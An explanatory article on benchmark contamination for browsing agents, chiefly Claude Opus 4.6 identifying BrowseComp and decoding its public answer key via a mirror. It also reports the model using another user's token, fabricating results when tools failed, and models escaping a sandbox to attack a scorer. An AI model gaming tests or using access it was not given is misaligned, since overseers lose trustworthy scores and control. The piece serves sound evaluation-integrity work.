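# Public benchmarks and browsing agents: how answer keys leak during a test, and what evaluators do about it

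## How browsing agents are tested with public benchmarks

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, and decoded the published answers. It did this in two of the 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

BrowseComp is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI models. OpenAI, which created it, published the questions on the public web with the answer key, the correct answers that a grader uses to score each reply. Benchmark makers commonly do this. Unlike people taking an ordinary exam, models taking BrowseComp can use the public web during the test.

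### What a browsing agent does in one run

A browsing agent is an AI model that searches the web, opens pages and often runs code over many steps to finish a task. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, finds the requests in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model. Developers describe a new model and its tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical set of tools. For one test of hard academic questions, Anthropic gave the model web search, a tool that fetches pages, code execution, and a way to call tools from inside a program.

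A run starts when the harness sends the model a question. The model writes a search query and gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets. It picks an address, and the fetch tool returns the text of that page. If the page links to a large table, such as forty thousand rows of ship arrivals, the model can write a short program to filter it. The harness runs the program on an isolated machine and returns the output. Many searches find nothing useful, so the model tries other words, another language or another archive. Eventually it stops and gives an answer. Evaluators can then read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results.

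These runs can get very long. Models read text in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each, and can process only a limited number at once, so the harness condenses the older part of the record when it nears that limit. Steel.dev's leaderboard of BrowseComp results lists a budget of ten million tokens for Claude Opus 5, roughly the text of eighty novels. Some developers also run several agents in parallel on the same question.

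This loop has no step that distinguishes a page that helps with a question from one that gives away the answer. The fetch tool opens either kind unless the evaluator has blocked the page.

### Why developers publish the questions and the key

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, give them to a model and have a grader compare the replies with the answer key. The grader may be a simple program that looks for an exact match. Increasingly, it is a second AI model, because a simple program can miss that "4 July 1911" and "July 4th, 1911" are the same answer.

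The first benefit of a published test is that outsiders can reproduce its results. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, part of an open collection of test code, reimplements OpenAI's evaluation and reports scores for some of the same models. GPT-4o without browsing scored 0.6% in OpenAI's test and 0.9% in the reproduction. With browsing, it scored 1.9% in OpenAI's test and 2.5% in the reproduction (on the first 276 questions). The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% in OpenAI's test and 10% in the reproduction (on the first 100).

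One part of the comparison did not come out so well. BrowseComp also asks each model how confident it is, and the evaluators compute a calibration error from the replies. OpenAI's paper did not give its formula, so the contributors used a standard one, the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

To calculate calibration error, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence in each bin, and weights that gap by the bin's size. A model that gives 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten scores zero. For o1 the contributors got 48% where OpenAI had 65%, and for GPT-4o without browsing they got 56% where OpenAI had 69%. The small sample may explain some of the o1 gap, but the missing formula is also a likely cause. The accuracy figures, for which the questions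 and key were available, agreed closely.

Openness also allows comparison between companies. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on BrowseComp and many other public tests. It also includes internal tests such as "Internal Design Tasks", on which GPT-6 Astra scores 50.0%. Outsiders cannot run a rival model on the same tasks, so they cannot tell whether that score is good.

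Outsiders can also check a public benchmark for errors. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a theoretical physics benchmark, after reviewers flagged them as underspecified, ambiguous or misprinted. Faults like these can lower every model's score, and outsiders can't find them if the questions are private.

Cost limits this checking. At May 2025 prices, Inspect Evals put a full pass over BrowseComp at about $20 for GPT-4o and $350 to $400 for o1, which was too much for people paying for it themselves. Today's settings are far more expensive. If Claude Opus 5 used its whole budget of ten million tokens on every question, at the $5 per million input tokens that Steel.dev lists, one pass would cost about $63,000. Real runs surely average well below that, but few independent groups will reproduce a top score at its original settings.

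### What BrowseComp asks

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025. Each of its 1,266 questions has one short answer that is hard to find and easy to check. An invented question of the same type would be:

> A doctoral thesis on the mosses of a North Atlantic island group, finished between 1960 and 1975, thanks a lighthouse keeper whose brother once kept goal for the national football team. What is the title of the thesis?

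Someone who has the thesis can write this question in ten minutes by working outwards from the acknowledgements page. Answering it requires combining football records, lighthouse staff lists and university catalogues, some of them probably not in English. Checking a proposed title takes a couple of page views, or one comparison for a grader with the answer key. The grading model returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

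DRACO, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, asks for whole research reports and has a model mark them against rubrics written by experts. Anthropic notes in its Fable 5.1 system card that, according to DRACO's paper, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same. BrowseComp avoids most of that uncertainty because its answers are only a few words long, but this also means that a single line on a web page can give away a whole answer. OpenAI encrypted BrowseComp's entries, but anyone who runs the test has to be able to decrypt them.

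### Scores from 2025 to 2026

When BrowseComp was released, ordinary models answered few of its questions correctly. GPT-4o with browsing got 1.9% right, or about 24 questions. Browsing alone evidently did not help much, since o1 got five times as many right without it. Agents built for long research did far better. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results, lists 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 68.9% for its ChatGPT agent. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that by June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

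| Date | System | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.6% | Inspect Evals |
| 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | Inspect Evals |
| 2025 | o1, no browsing | 9.9% | Inspect Evals |
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Wizwand |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | R&D World |
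| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | R&D World |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |

The scores in the last three rows are very close, with GPT-6 Astra leading Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions. With 1,266 questions and a score near 91%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 0.8 points, so readers can learn little from the order of the three. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which raises the scores slightly. A handful of leaked answers could now decide which model comes first, whereas they would have made no difference in 2025, when the gaps were tens of points wide.

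A BrowseComp score depends on the model's tools, budget and harness as well as the model itself, and two companies rarely use the same ones. For example, Steel.dev lists two results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 69.0% when the harness condensed older text and 78.6% when the harness discarded it.

BrowseComp may also be disappearing from launch reports. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections for single-agent and multi-agent BrowseComp tests. The agentic search chapter in the September card for Fable 5.1 covers two other benchmarks and has no BrowseComp section, and OpenAI's table gives no BrowseComp score for that model.

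### Answers in the training data and answers on the web

Suppose someone solves the thesis question above and posts it on a forum, with the title, to show how hard it was. That post can spoil the test in two ways.

A crawler, a program that collects web pages for training data, may pick up the post. A model trained on the post could then give the title months later without searching. This is called training contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. It is hard to detect from outside because a remembered answer can look the same as a reasoned one. It can also affect a model that has no tools.

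Developers take seriously the risk that a model saw test material in training, but they cannot always rule it out. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems drawn from paper abstracts of June 2026, the month the model's training data ends. The company wrote that it had not checked for overlap and that some contamination was possible. OpenAI was concerned that models might have read in training about the older software flaws in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit.

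Benchmark answers can also reach a browsing agent without being in its training data. During a test, the agent may type part of a question into its search tool and find a forum post that contains the answer. Retrieving test material from the web during a test is called search-time contamination, and it can affect a model whose training ended years before the benchmark was written. It also depends on the date of the test. If the answer to a question is posted on a forum between March and June, the same model can score higher in June without having improved. Evaluators can detect this more easily than contamination from training, because the transcript records both the search and the page the agent opened.

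Benchmark authors developed the canary string to guard against leaks through training data. It is a unique piece of text that an author puts in the benchmark's files, usually containing a long random sequence of characters, so nobody would write it by accident. A developer who finds the string in a crawled page knows that there is test material around it and can drop the page before training. If a finished model can reproduce the string, its training data very probably included a file that contained it.

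Canary strings work only if developers look for them and people who copy the benchmark keep them in the copy. The forum post about the thesis would not contain one, since people who discuss a question seldom include the string. BrowseComp's entries do have a canary, which is also used in their encryption. But developers filter training data before the model exists, so the filter doesn't stop a browsing agent from opening a marked page during a test. The agent gets the page's text, including the canary, unless the evaluator has built a check for the string into the fetch tool.

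## How Claude Opus 4.6 reached the BrowseComp answer key

Claude Opus 4.6 reached BrowseComp's answer key while working as a team of agents, a setup Anthropic describes in the model's February 2026 system card. One instance of the model, the orchestrator, receives the question. It has no tools for searching or reading and can only start other instances, called subagents, and assign each one part of the work. The subagents search the web, fetch pages and run code, and the orchestrator uses what they find to decide what to try next.

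Each subagent has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator can use up to one million tokens in total, and the harness condenses its context whenever it reaches 50,000. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort. The orchestrator and its subagents answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, 2.8 percentage points more than the best single agent.

### From an ordinary search to the key

According to The Decoder, the model first made hundreds of failed searches, and in one case it processed about 30 million tokens from dozens of platforms in twelve languages. That is three times Anthropic's limit for a single agent on a BrowseComp question. BrowseComp questions require persistent searching, so an evaluator reading the transcript up to this point would probably have found nothing odd.

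Then the model wrote that it would try something new and suggested that "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset". GAIA is another public benchmark for AI agents. The model also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat. Anthropic said the "extremely specific nature" of the question prompted the suspicion. The invented question about the moss thesis is also suspiciously specific. Someone who wanted that thesis would ask for it by author or university, and would be unlikely to mention a lighthouse keeper's brother.

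Anthropic had already seen this reaction during training, when Opus 4.6 sometimes raised the possibility of a test after getting stuck and concluding that the problem was impossible or the environment broken. In one example, the database it had to use was empty, and in another, the theorem it had to prove was false. Anthropic also monitored patterns of activity inside the model that its researchers associate with awareness of testing. One group of these patterns became active for genuine reasons in about one in a thousand training transcripts. The model is stuck in much the same way when hundreds of searches have failed to answer a BrowseComp question. In that case, its suspicion that someone had made up the question was correct, and was also a good explanation for the failed searches.

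The model next tried to identify the test it was taking. It compared its question with 122 of GAIA's validation questions, which are public so that developers can try out their systems, and ruled GAIA out. It checked other known benchmarks in the same way. Eventually the orchestrator sent subagents to search for BrowseComp and for how OpenAI had encoded the answers.

Anthropic calls this the first documented case of a model working backwards to identify and solve an evaluation without knowing beforehand which benchmark it was. But Opus 4.6 may well have read about BrowseComp in training, since OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 and the model's training data includes public web pages up to May 2025. It still had to work out that this particular question came from BrowseComp.

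The cipher was simple and its password was public, so the model could write its own decoding program. When its fetch tool could not read the file format of the encoded answers, the model searched for a copy of the dataset on another site and found one in a format it could read. It decoded all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one.

In one of the two successful runs, the model checked the decoded answer with a normal web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the decoded answer directly. The check gave the answer some independent support, which would matter to anyone relying on it. But it hardly made the run a better measure of search ability, because the model had skipped the hard part, finding the answer.

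### The attempts that failed

On 16 other tasks, the model tried the same strategy and did not get a usable key. Six attempts failed because a site required a login and three because the encoded file was not plain text, according to Anthropic's counts as given in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a hostile post on a security blog.

The blogger argues that real access controls worked, and that the interesting part is how the model got around a file-type restriction by finding a mirror. The counts fit this argument. The file format stopped some attempts because the model found no readable copy, and only delayed a successful one in which it did. A login requirement is a stronger barrier because the model can't get a password by searching more.

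However, a login may only keep an agent out if the agent can't reach any credentials. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 for their own work, one of them asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. Another time, it found a token for the company's chat service and used that to reach a tool it had not been given. Nobody has reported anything similar from the BrowseComp runs, but an evaluator who relies on logins should make sure the agent's machine holds no spare tokens.

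In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. The strategy rarely worked, succeeding in two of 18 tries. Outside a test, a user with a real but oddly specific question could pay for millions of tokens while the agent tried to work out which benchmark the question came from.

### How common the behavior was

The model turned to this strategy on 18 of 1,266 tasks, or 1.4%. It did so after its ordinary searches had failed, so the number of very hard questions is also a useful comparison. At 86.6% accuracy, the team got about 170 questions wrong. Some of the 18 may not be among those, but the comparison suggests that the behavior was not especially rare once ordinary searches had failed.

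The Decoder also reports that "such cases" made up 0.87% of tasks for the team of agents and 0.24% for the single agent. These figures seem to measure something else, since 18 tasks would be 1.4%. They match two counts in the system card's list of corrections, where Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the team's results and three in the single agent's:

11 / 1,266 = 0.87%
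3 / 1,266 = 0.24%

On this reading, the two decoded answers are among the team's 11, and the model got the other nine by some other unintended route. Correcting for all 11 lowered the team's score by only about a quarter of a point.

The team's rate is more than three times the single agent's, but the comparison is based on 14 cases. If the two setups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to three would occur about 6% of the time. A real difference is still plausible, because a team that reads more pages has more chances to come across a leaked answer.

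Anthropic considers the pattern reproducible because 18 runs arrived at the same strategy independently. That seems right for this model in this setup, since the runs went from failed searches to looking for the benchmark even though the questions differed. But all 18 used the same model, so they are weak evidence of how often another company's agent would do the same.

Evidence on other agents mostly concerns something simpler. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several agents, mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, on medical exam questions. They flagged every search whose results included a dataset-hosting site, an exam-preparation site or an address containing a benchmark's name. On the MedXpertQA benchmark, the agent made flagged searches for 994 of 2,450 questions, but it opened a page that gave away the answer for only 23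 questions. A search engine can return such sites for an innocent medical query, so the 994 can't be read as a count of attempts to find the test. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in treating a flagged search as a sign that the agent was looking for the dataset.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models repair faults in real software. It found that a later Claude model, Opus 4.8 Max, had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful repairs. This is far more frequent than anything in the BrowseComp case, but a model can do it without identifying the benchmark, since programmers routinely look up existing fixes.

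### Recognizing a test and using its key

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably taking a test. It is separate from cheating, and either can happen without the other.

Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested on BrowseComp, and this led it to the answer key. In two other cases, recognizing a test and finding a leaked answer happened separately. In 2024, Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of documents and asked Claude 3 Opus a question that only that sentence could answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the model recognized the test, but this gave it no advantage because the answer was already in the documents. In one of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, Tongyi Deep Research was partway through reasoning about a medical question when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the answer. It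 abandoned its reasoning and adopted that answer, which did not require knowing that it was being tested.

By then, it was well documented that models could recognize when they were being tested. The Decoder cites a study by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and at MATS, a training program for safety researchers. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hit rate of 0.95 at telling tests from real tasks in agentic scenarios, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized some of its safety tests. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo could not rule out that the recognition had contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

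The best figures for Opus 4.6 come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of the model over three working days. Anthropic published the results in the system card.

| Result | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
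| Recognized a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognizing the institute's tests when asked, but it mentioned being tested least often without being asked. An evaluator who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Apollo, however, saw so many remarks about testing from early versions of the same model that it decided its preliminary results were not much evidence either way, and gave no formal assessment. The two groups used different scenarios, which may explain the difference.

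Anthropic also tried to measure what the awareness does to behavior. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one describing an AI in a simulated test conversation and the other an AI in an ordinary conversation. They recorded the model's internal activity for each and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction, v, that represents the difference between testing and normal use. They then ran safety tests while weakening that direction in every layer of the model:

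h′ = h − 0.1v

Here h is the layer's normal activity and h′ is the altered activity. The researchers scaled v so that a strength of 1 equaled the average size of the activity in the model's middle layer. Above a strength of about 0.1, the model's output became strange.

Weakening this direction made the model mention tests less and cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Weakening three other directions linked to testing had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, framing people for crimes and sabotaging research, misbehavior stayed near zero throughout. Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in cooperation, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The model may behave worse when it takes a situation to be real, or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it notices misuse, in which case it would ask this with real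 users too.

Weakening the same direction made no significant difference on two sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Knowing that a question comes from a biology test does not tell the model the answer. Recognizing the test helped on BrowseComp because the agent could search for it by name and the answer key was online.

Models can also represent a test internally without mentioning it. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used a second model to describe the first model's internal activity at 50 points in each reply. A reply counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Under this lenient rule, the rate of awareness was very high even among replies that didn't mention one. This is less of a problem for BrowseComp than it sounds, because a model's searches for the answer key appear in the transcript even if it doesn't mention its suspicion.

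Newer models show more of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's automated behavioral audit scored 6 or higher on a ten-point scale, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A 6 means that a judge connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice by the model. These percentages can't be compared with the UK institute's 2.3%, which was measured with a different method. cheema criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The change is easy to see in the BrowseComp transcript, where Opus 4.6 stopped researching the question and started looking for the answer key.

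### Intent, and Anthropic's conclusion

It is harder to establish whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive anyone. It wrote out its suspicion and plan openly, which does not look like concealment. Its wider record is mixed. Anthropic found no reasoning text that gave an actively deceptive picture of what the model went on to do, but described its tools for checking this as limited. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes made up results when tools failed on difficult agent tasks.

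A program can defeat a test without intending to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2001 experiment with small programs that copied themselves and evolved. The researchers used a test environment to filter out certain programs, but some evolved to stop copying themselves when they received that environment's inputs, which got them past the filter. These programs had no understanding of what a test was. Opus 4.6 is far more capable and did write about being in a test, but a strong push to produce an answer would be enough to explain what it did.

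Anthropic does not classify the behavior as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, lists the case as a hazard, meaning it caused no harm but makes later harm plausible. That classification should not carry much weight, because an AI system wrote it and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

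Anthropic says the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a task, particularly in long and expensive runs. It wants researchers to treat the integrity of evaluations as a continuing adversarial problem rather than a one-time design decision. The mirror is a good argument for this view. The original file's format kept the model's fetch tool from reading the answers until the model found another copy. Whoever posted that copy did not need to know about Anthropic's test, and a new one can appear the day after an evaluator finishes checking.

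## Why encrypting a published answer key does not keep agents out

OpenAI published BrowseComp's questions and answers in scrambled form, so they can't be read directly. According to The Decoder, the scrambling uses XOR, one of the simplest operations in computing. OpenAI also published the key needed to reverse it.

### How XOR encoding works

Computers store each letter as a number. Programmers often write these numbers in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits that run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. In hexadecimal, a capital H is 48 and a small k is 6B. Suppose the text to hide is the single letter H and the key is the single letter k. XOR compares the two numbers bit by bit, giving a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match:

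```
H        48    0100 1000
k        6B    0110 1011
result   23    0010 0011
```

The number 23 stands for the character #, so a reader of the encoded file sees #. Applying the key again flips the same bits back, so 23 XOR 6B gives 48, the original H. For a longer text, the program works through the key letter by letter and starts over when it reaches the end of the key. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, so anyone who has the key can decode the text.

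XOR with a short key is weak even if the key is secret. Someone who knows that # stands for H can recover the key, 6B, by calculating 23 XOR 48. A maintainer who wanted to hide the answers would need a stronger cipher as well as a secret key.

BrowseComp's decryption key is public by design. Inspect Evals explains that each entry contains a question, an answer and the canary string that decrypts both. The Decoder describes the key as part of the source code instead, but the code is also public, so an agent could get the key either way. OpenAI also published the decoding method. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns that encrypted test data becomes vulnerable if the private key is exposed, as BrowseComp's key already is.

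### What the encryption was meant to stop

Publishing encrypted test data together with its decryption key follows advice that researchers gave before browsing agents were common. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues recommended it in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) and suggested that a password-protected archive would be enough.

The researchers who proposed encrypting test data were worried about training contamination, which is very hard to detect afterwards. They therefore proposed treating any test data that a crawler could read as compromised. A crawler gathers pages in bulk and doesn't look up a key for each file, so even a weak cipher with a published key keeps it from collecting readable text. The researchers explicitly assumed that evaluators and developers were sincere and wanted clean tests, and they left defenses against cheating to others.

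Hiding answers from crawlers requires encryption with a key, because some crawling systems automatically unpack compressed files and reverse common encodings. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, uses Base64 to protect the answers in its data files. Its documentation calls this "encryption", but Base64 only rewrites data in a set of 64 ordinary characters. It has no key, and most programming languages can reverse it with one command. WebForge uses it to stop agents from reading answers in a page's source, which is harder than stopping a crawler, even though Base64 is weaker than encryption with a key. The test sites also return plausible but wrong confirmation codes after common mistakes. This catches careless work, but an agent can still decode the correct code without doing the task.

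*BetterBench* (2024), which proposes criteria for judging benchmarks, recommends that developers either include a canary string or encrypt the test files and publish the decryption key. BrowseComp does both.

Encryption also keeps an agent from finding the official answer key by accident. Search engines index the words on a page, and an encrypted entry contains none of the question's words, so an agent that pastes part of a question into its search tool will not find the official file.

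It is harder to tell how well the encryption has protected training data. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BrowseComp questions without access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Some of GPT-5.5's answers could have come from decoded copies of the answer key in its training data. The paper attributes the result to the model's broad knowledge, which is plausible because the facts behind each question are on ordinary web pages, which benchmark maintainers cannot encrypt. The 28% is therefore weak evidence that decoded answers reached the training data.

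Unlike a crawler, a browsing agent has a particular question to answer, and it can read documentation and write and run a program. Claude Opus 4.6 needed only these abilities to decode the key. The assumption that developers are sincere held in that case, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to spoil the test. The protection failed because the model itself looked for the answers during the test, a possibility that Jacovi and colleagues had not considered.

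### Was it really encryption?

A flyingpenguin blog post disputes the claim that the model "decrypted" BrowseComp. It calls the scheme obfuscation, which makes text awkward to read without controlling who can read it, and compares it to a lock with the key still in it. The post says, "If you have the key, you have decrypted data." By this account, the model copied a short function from a public repository and ran it on a file that included the key, which required little skill.

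One test for telling obfuscation from access control is whether a stranger with unlimited patience and everything on the public web could eventually read the answers. If so, the protection is obfuscation. A login is access control because it blocks people without an account, no matter how much they have read. BrowseComp's scheme is clearly obfuscation by this test, as the blogger says.

The complaint about the word "decrypted" is less convincing. In technical usage, decrypting a text normally means recovering it with the key, which Claude Opus 4.6 did. The Decoder's headline exaggerates when it says the model "cracked the encryption", because cracking a cipher means recovering the text without being given the key.

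The blogger recounts the steps before the decoding and calls only the discovery of the mirror interesting, but the other steps deserve some credit too. A programmer given the file and the method would finish in minutes, whereas the model had to work out which test it was taking and find both the file and the method unprompted. The cipher added almost nothing to the difficulty. If OpenAI had used the strongest cipher available but still published the key, the model would have had to call a different function in its program, and little else would have changed.

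According to the blogger, three later benchmarks derived from BrowseComp copied its scheme, and the original design was a plain mistake. The scheme was a reasonable defense against crawlers, which don't follow leads, but OpenAI used it to protect a test for agents that follow obscure leads across the web. The criticism is fair, and others saw the problem before Anthropic's report. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues) warned in August 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple gating or encryption. The same paper recommended BrowseComp over general knowledge tests for evaluating search agents, because its questions require searching.

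### Published keys, logins and secret keys

A maintainer who wants more protection can put the dataset behind a login or keep the key private. Both limit access, but neither controls what people do with a copy once they have one.

| Protection | What an agent needs | How one mirror defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding with a published key | The file, the public method and a tool that runs code | Someone posts the decoded text, and an agent only has to open the page |
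| Gated dataset | An account that has accepted the terms, or a working access token | Someone with an account uploads the files to a site without a login |
| Key that only the maintainer holds | The key itself, or a way into the maintainer's systems | Someone with access publishes the answers, or outsiders solve the questions and post their solutions |

Pang and colleagues examined runs in which agents opened copies of BrowseComp entries with the reference answers in plain text. In one run, the agent wrote that a page might contain the answer directly, opened it, and gave the listed answer without having to decrypt anything. Anyone who decrypts the file to run the benchmark can create such a copy, perhaps by saving results in a public folder. Agents that find the copy can then read the answers even though the original file is encrypted.

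Jacovi and colleagues foresaw this and suggested a license that forbids distributing altered versions. They admitted that decrypted text might not legally count as an altered version, and said the license was mainly meant to encourage well-meaning people to keep the data encrypted. The license does nothing about a careless upload that has already happened.

Gating has the same weakness. Jacovi and colleagues mentioned it in a footnote as another way to block crawlers, but added that it would not stop people from passing the data on to less protected sites. Han and colleagues later found that this had happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Both were gated, but third parties had uploaded copies that anyone could open, and search agents from Perplexity found them. The researchers asked for a number of the copies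 to be taken down or gated.

A login stops an agent that has no account and finds no other copy, as happened in six of Opus 4.6's attempts. But everyone who accepts the terms receives the readable file, so the protection depends on every user being careful with it. A popular benchmark has more users who might upload it by accident.

If only the maintainer has the answers, ordinary users can't post them online where an agent could find them. The 2025 survey gives the older language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples. Their maintainers published the test questions but withheld the answers, and only an authorized evaluator could score a model.

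Running a scoring service takes the maintainer time and money. It is also less convenient for users, and many avoid it. Jacovi and colleagues checked five datasets with such services and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the data but used the public practice questions instead of submitting results. Publishing only the questions is also risky, because other people and agents can solve them and publish the answers. Pang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent opened another model's published transcript and found the answer to its own question. Encrypting the maintainer's answers would not have prevented this, because the agent got the answer from the transcript.

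An agent could also break into the maintainer's systems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026 in which models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's infrastructure. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system instead. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safety settings for the test, and a single case is little evidence of how often this would happen. But it does show that keeping a key secret depends on securing the machine that stores it.

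### Encryption with a key that stays secret

Encryption can protect a benchmark if nobody outside the test environment gets the decryption key. But a test has to bring the questions and the model together. If the evaluator sends private questions to a company's model over the internet, the company receives them in readable form. If the company sends its model to the evaluator, it risks leaking a very valuable secret.

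Chandran and colleagues proposed a way around this in *TRUCE* (2024). The evaluator encrypts the benchmark and the company encrypts the model. A protected computing environment then decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the results. Trask, Messing and colleagues tried this approach in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), running Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons.

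The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The chip creates a new key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and the cloud company's software can't read that key. Before uploading anything, both sides get a signed fingerprint of the running software from the chip and check that it matches the fingerprint of the code they agreed on. One side then uploads the model, and the other uploads the prompts. The evaluator receives overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

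The important difference from BrowseComp is that here neither the public nor the other party gets the key. The arrangement still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues note that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. In their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip manufacturers not to help Google read the prompts.

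The method doesn't fit a browsing agent well, either. To keep secrets from leaving the enclave, hidden code may call only approved functions that have no network access, but a browsing agent has to send out searches. An evaluator could keep the answer key in an enclave and let the agent search from elsewhere, but the questions would gradually leak because a search query can contain much of the question.

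### One answer or all of them

Leaks also differ in how many answers they expose. Pang and colleagues found one BrowseComp answer in a discussion thread where a user had corrected its spelling. They also found research papers that printed a question with its answer as an example. Such pages usually expose one answer or a handful, so an agent has to find the right page for its question.

An agent with the official BrowseComp file can decrypt every answer, because each entry includes its decryption key and the same method works on all of them. Opus 4.6 obtained the full answer key this way. A single leaked answer can raise a BrowseComp score by at most 1/1,266, or about 0.08 percentage points, but the full answer key could have raised the model's score from 86.6% to 100%.

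In Anthropic's test, a decoded answer key helped only the run that had it. It could do much more damage if the harness kept an agent's files from one question to the next, because the agent would need to find the key only once and could then look up every later answer on its own machine. Evaluators can prevent this by starting each question with a clean machine, but they can't stop someone from posting the decoded file, which would give the full set of answers to any agent that finds it.

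### What a canary string can still do

BrowseComp's canary string was meant to help developers keep the benchmark out of training data, but developers don't always filter for such strings. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the canary of BIG-bench, an older collection of tests. GPT-4 and two earlier Claude models had done the same. Google confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary and uses other methods to remove benchmark text.

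The post's author considers those methods weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that they are stronger, because they catch benchmark questions whether or not the canary string is present. The commenter has a good point about copies, since Han and colleagues found that people had cut the canary out of some copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. A filter that looked only for the string would have missed those copies. A developer could easily use both methods, though.

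BrowseComp uses its canary string both as the decryption key and as a marker for filtering the benchmark out of training data. An encoded copy has to keep the string, since nobody could decode the entries without it, but a plain-text copy doesn't need it. The string is therefore most likely to be missing from plain-text copies, which developers most need to remove, and to survive in encoded copies, which are useless as training text anyway.

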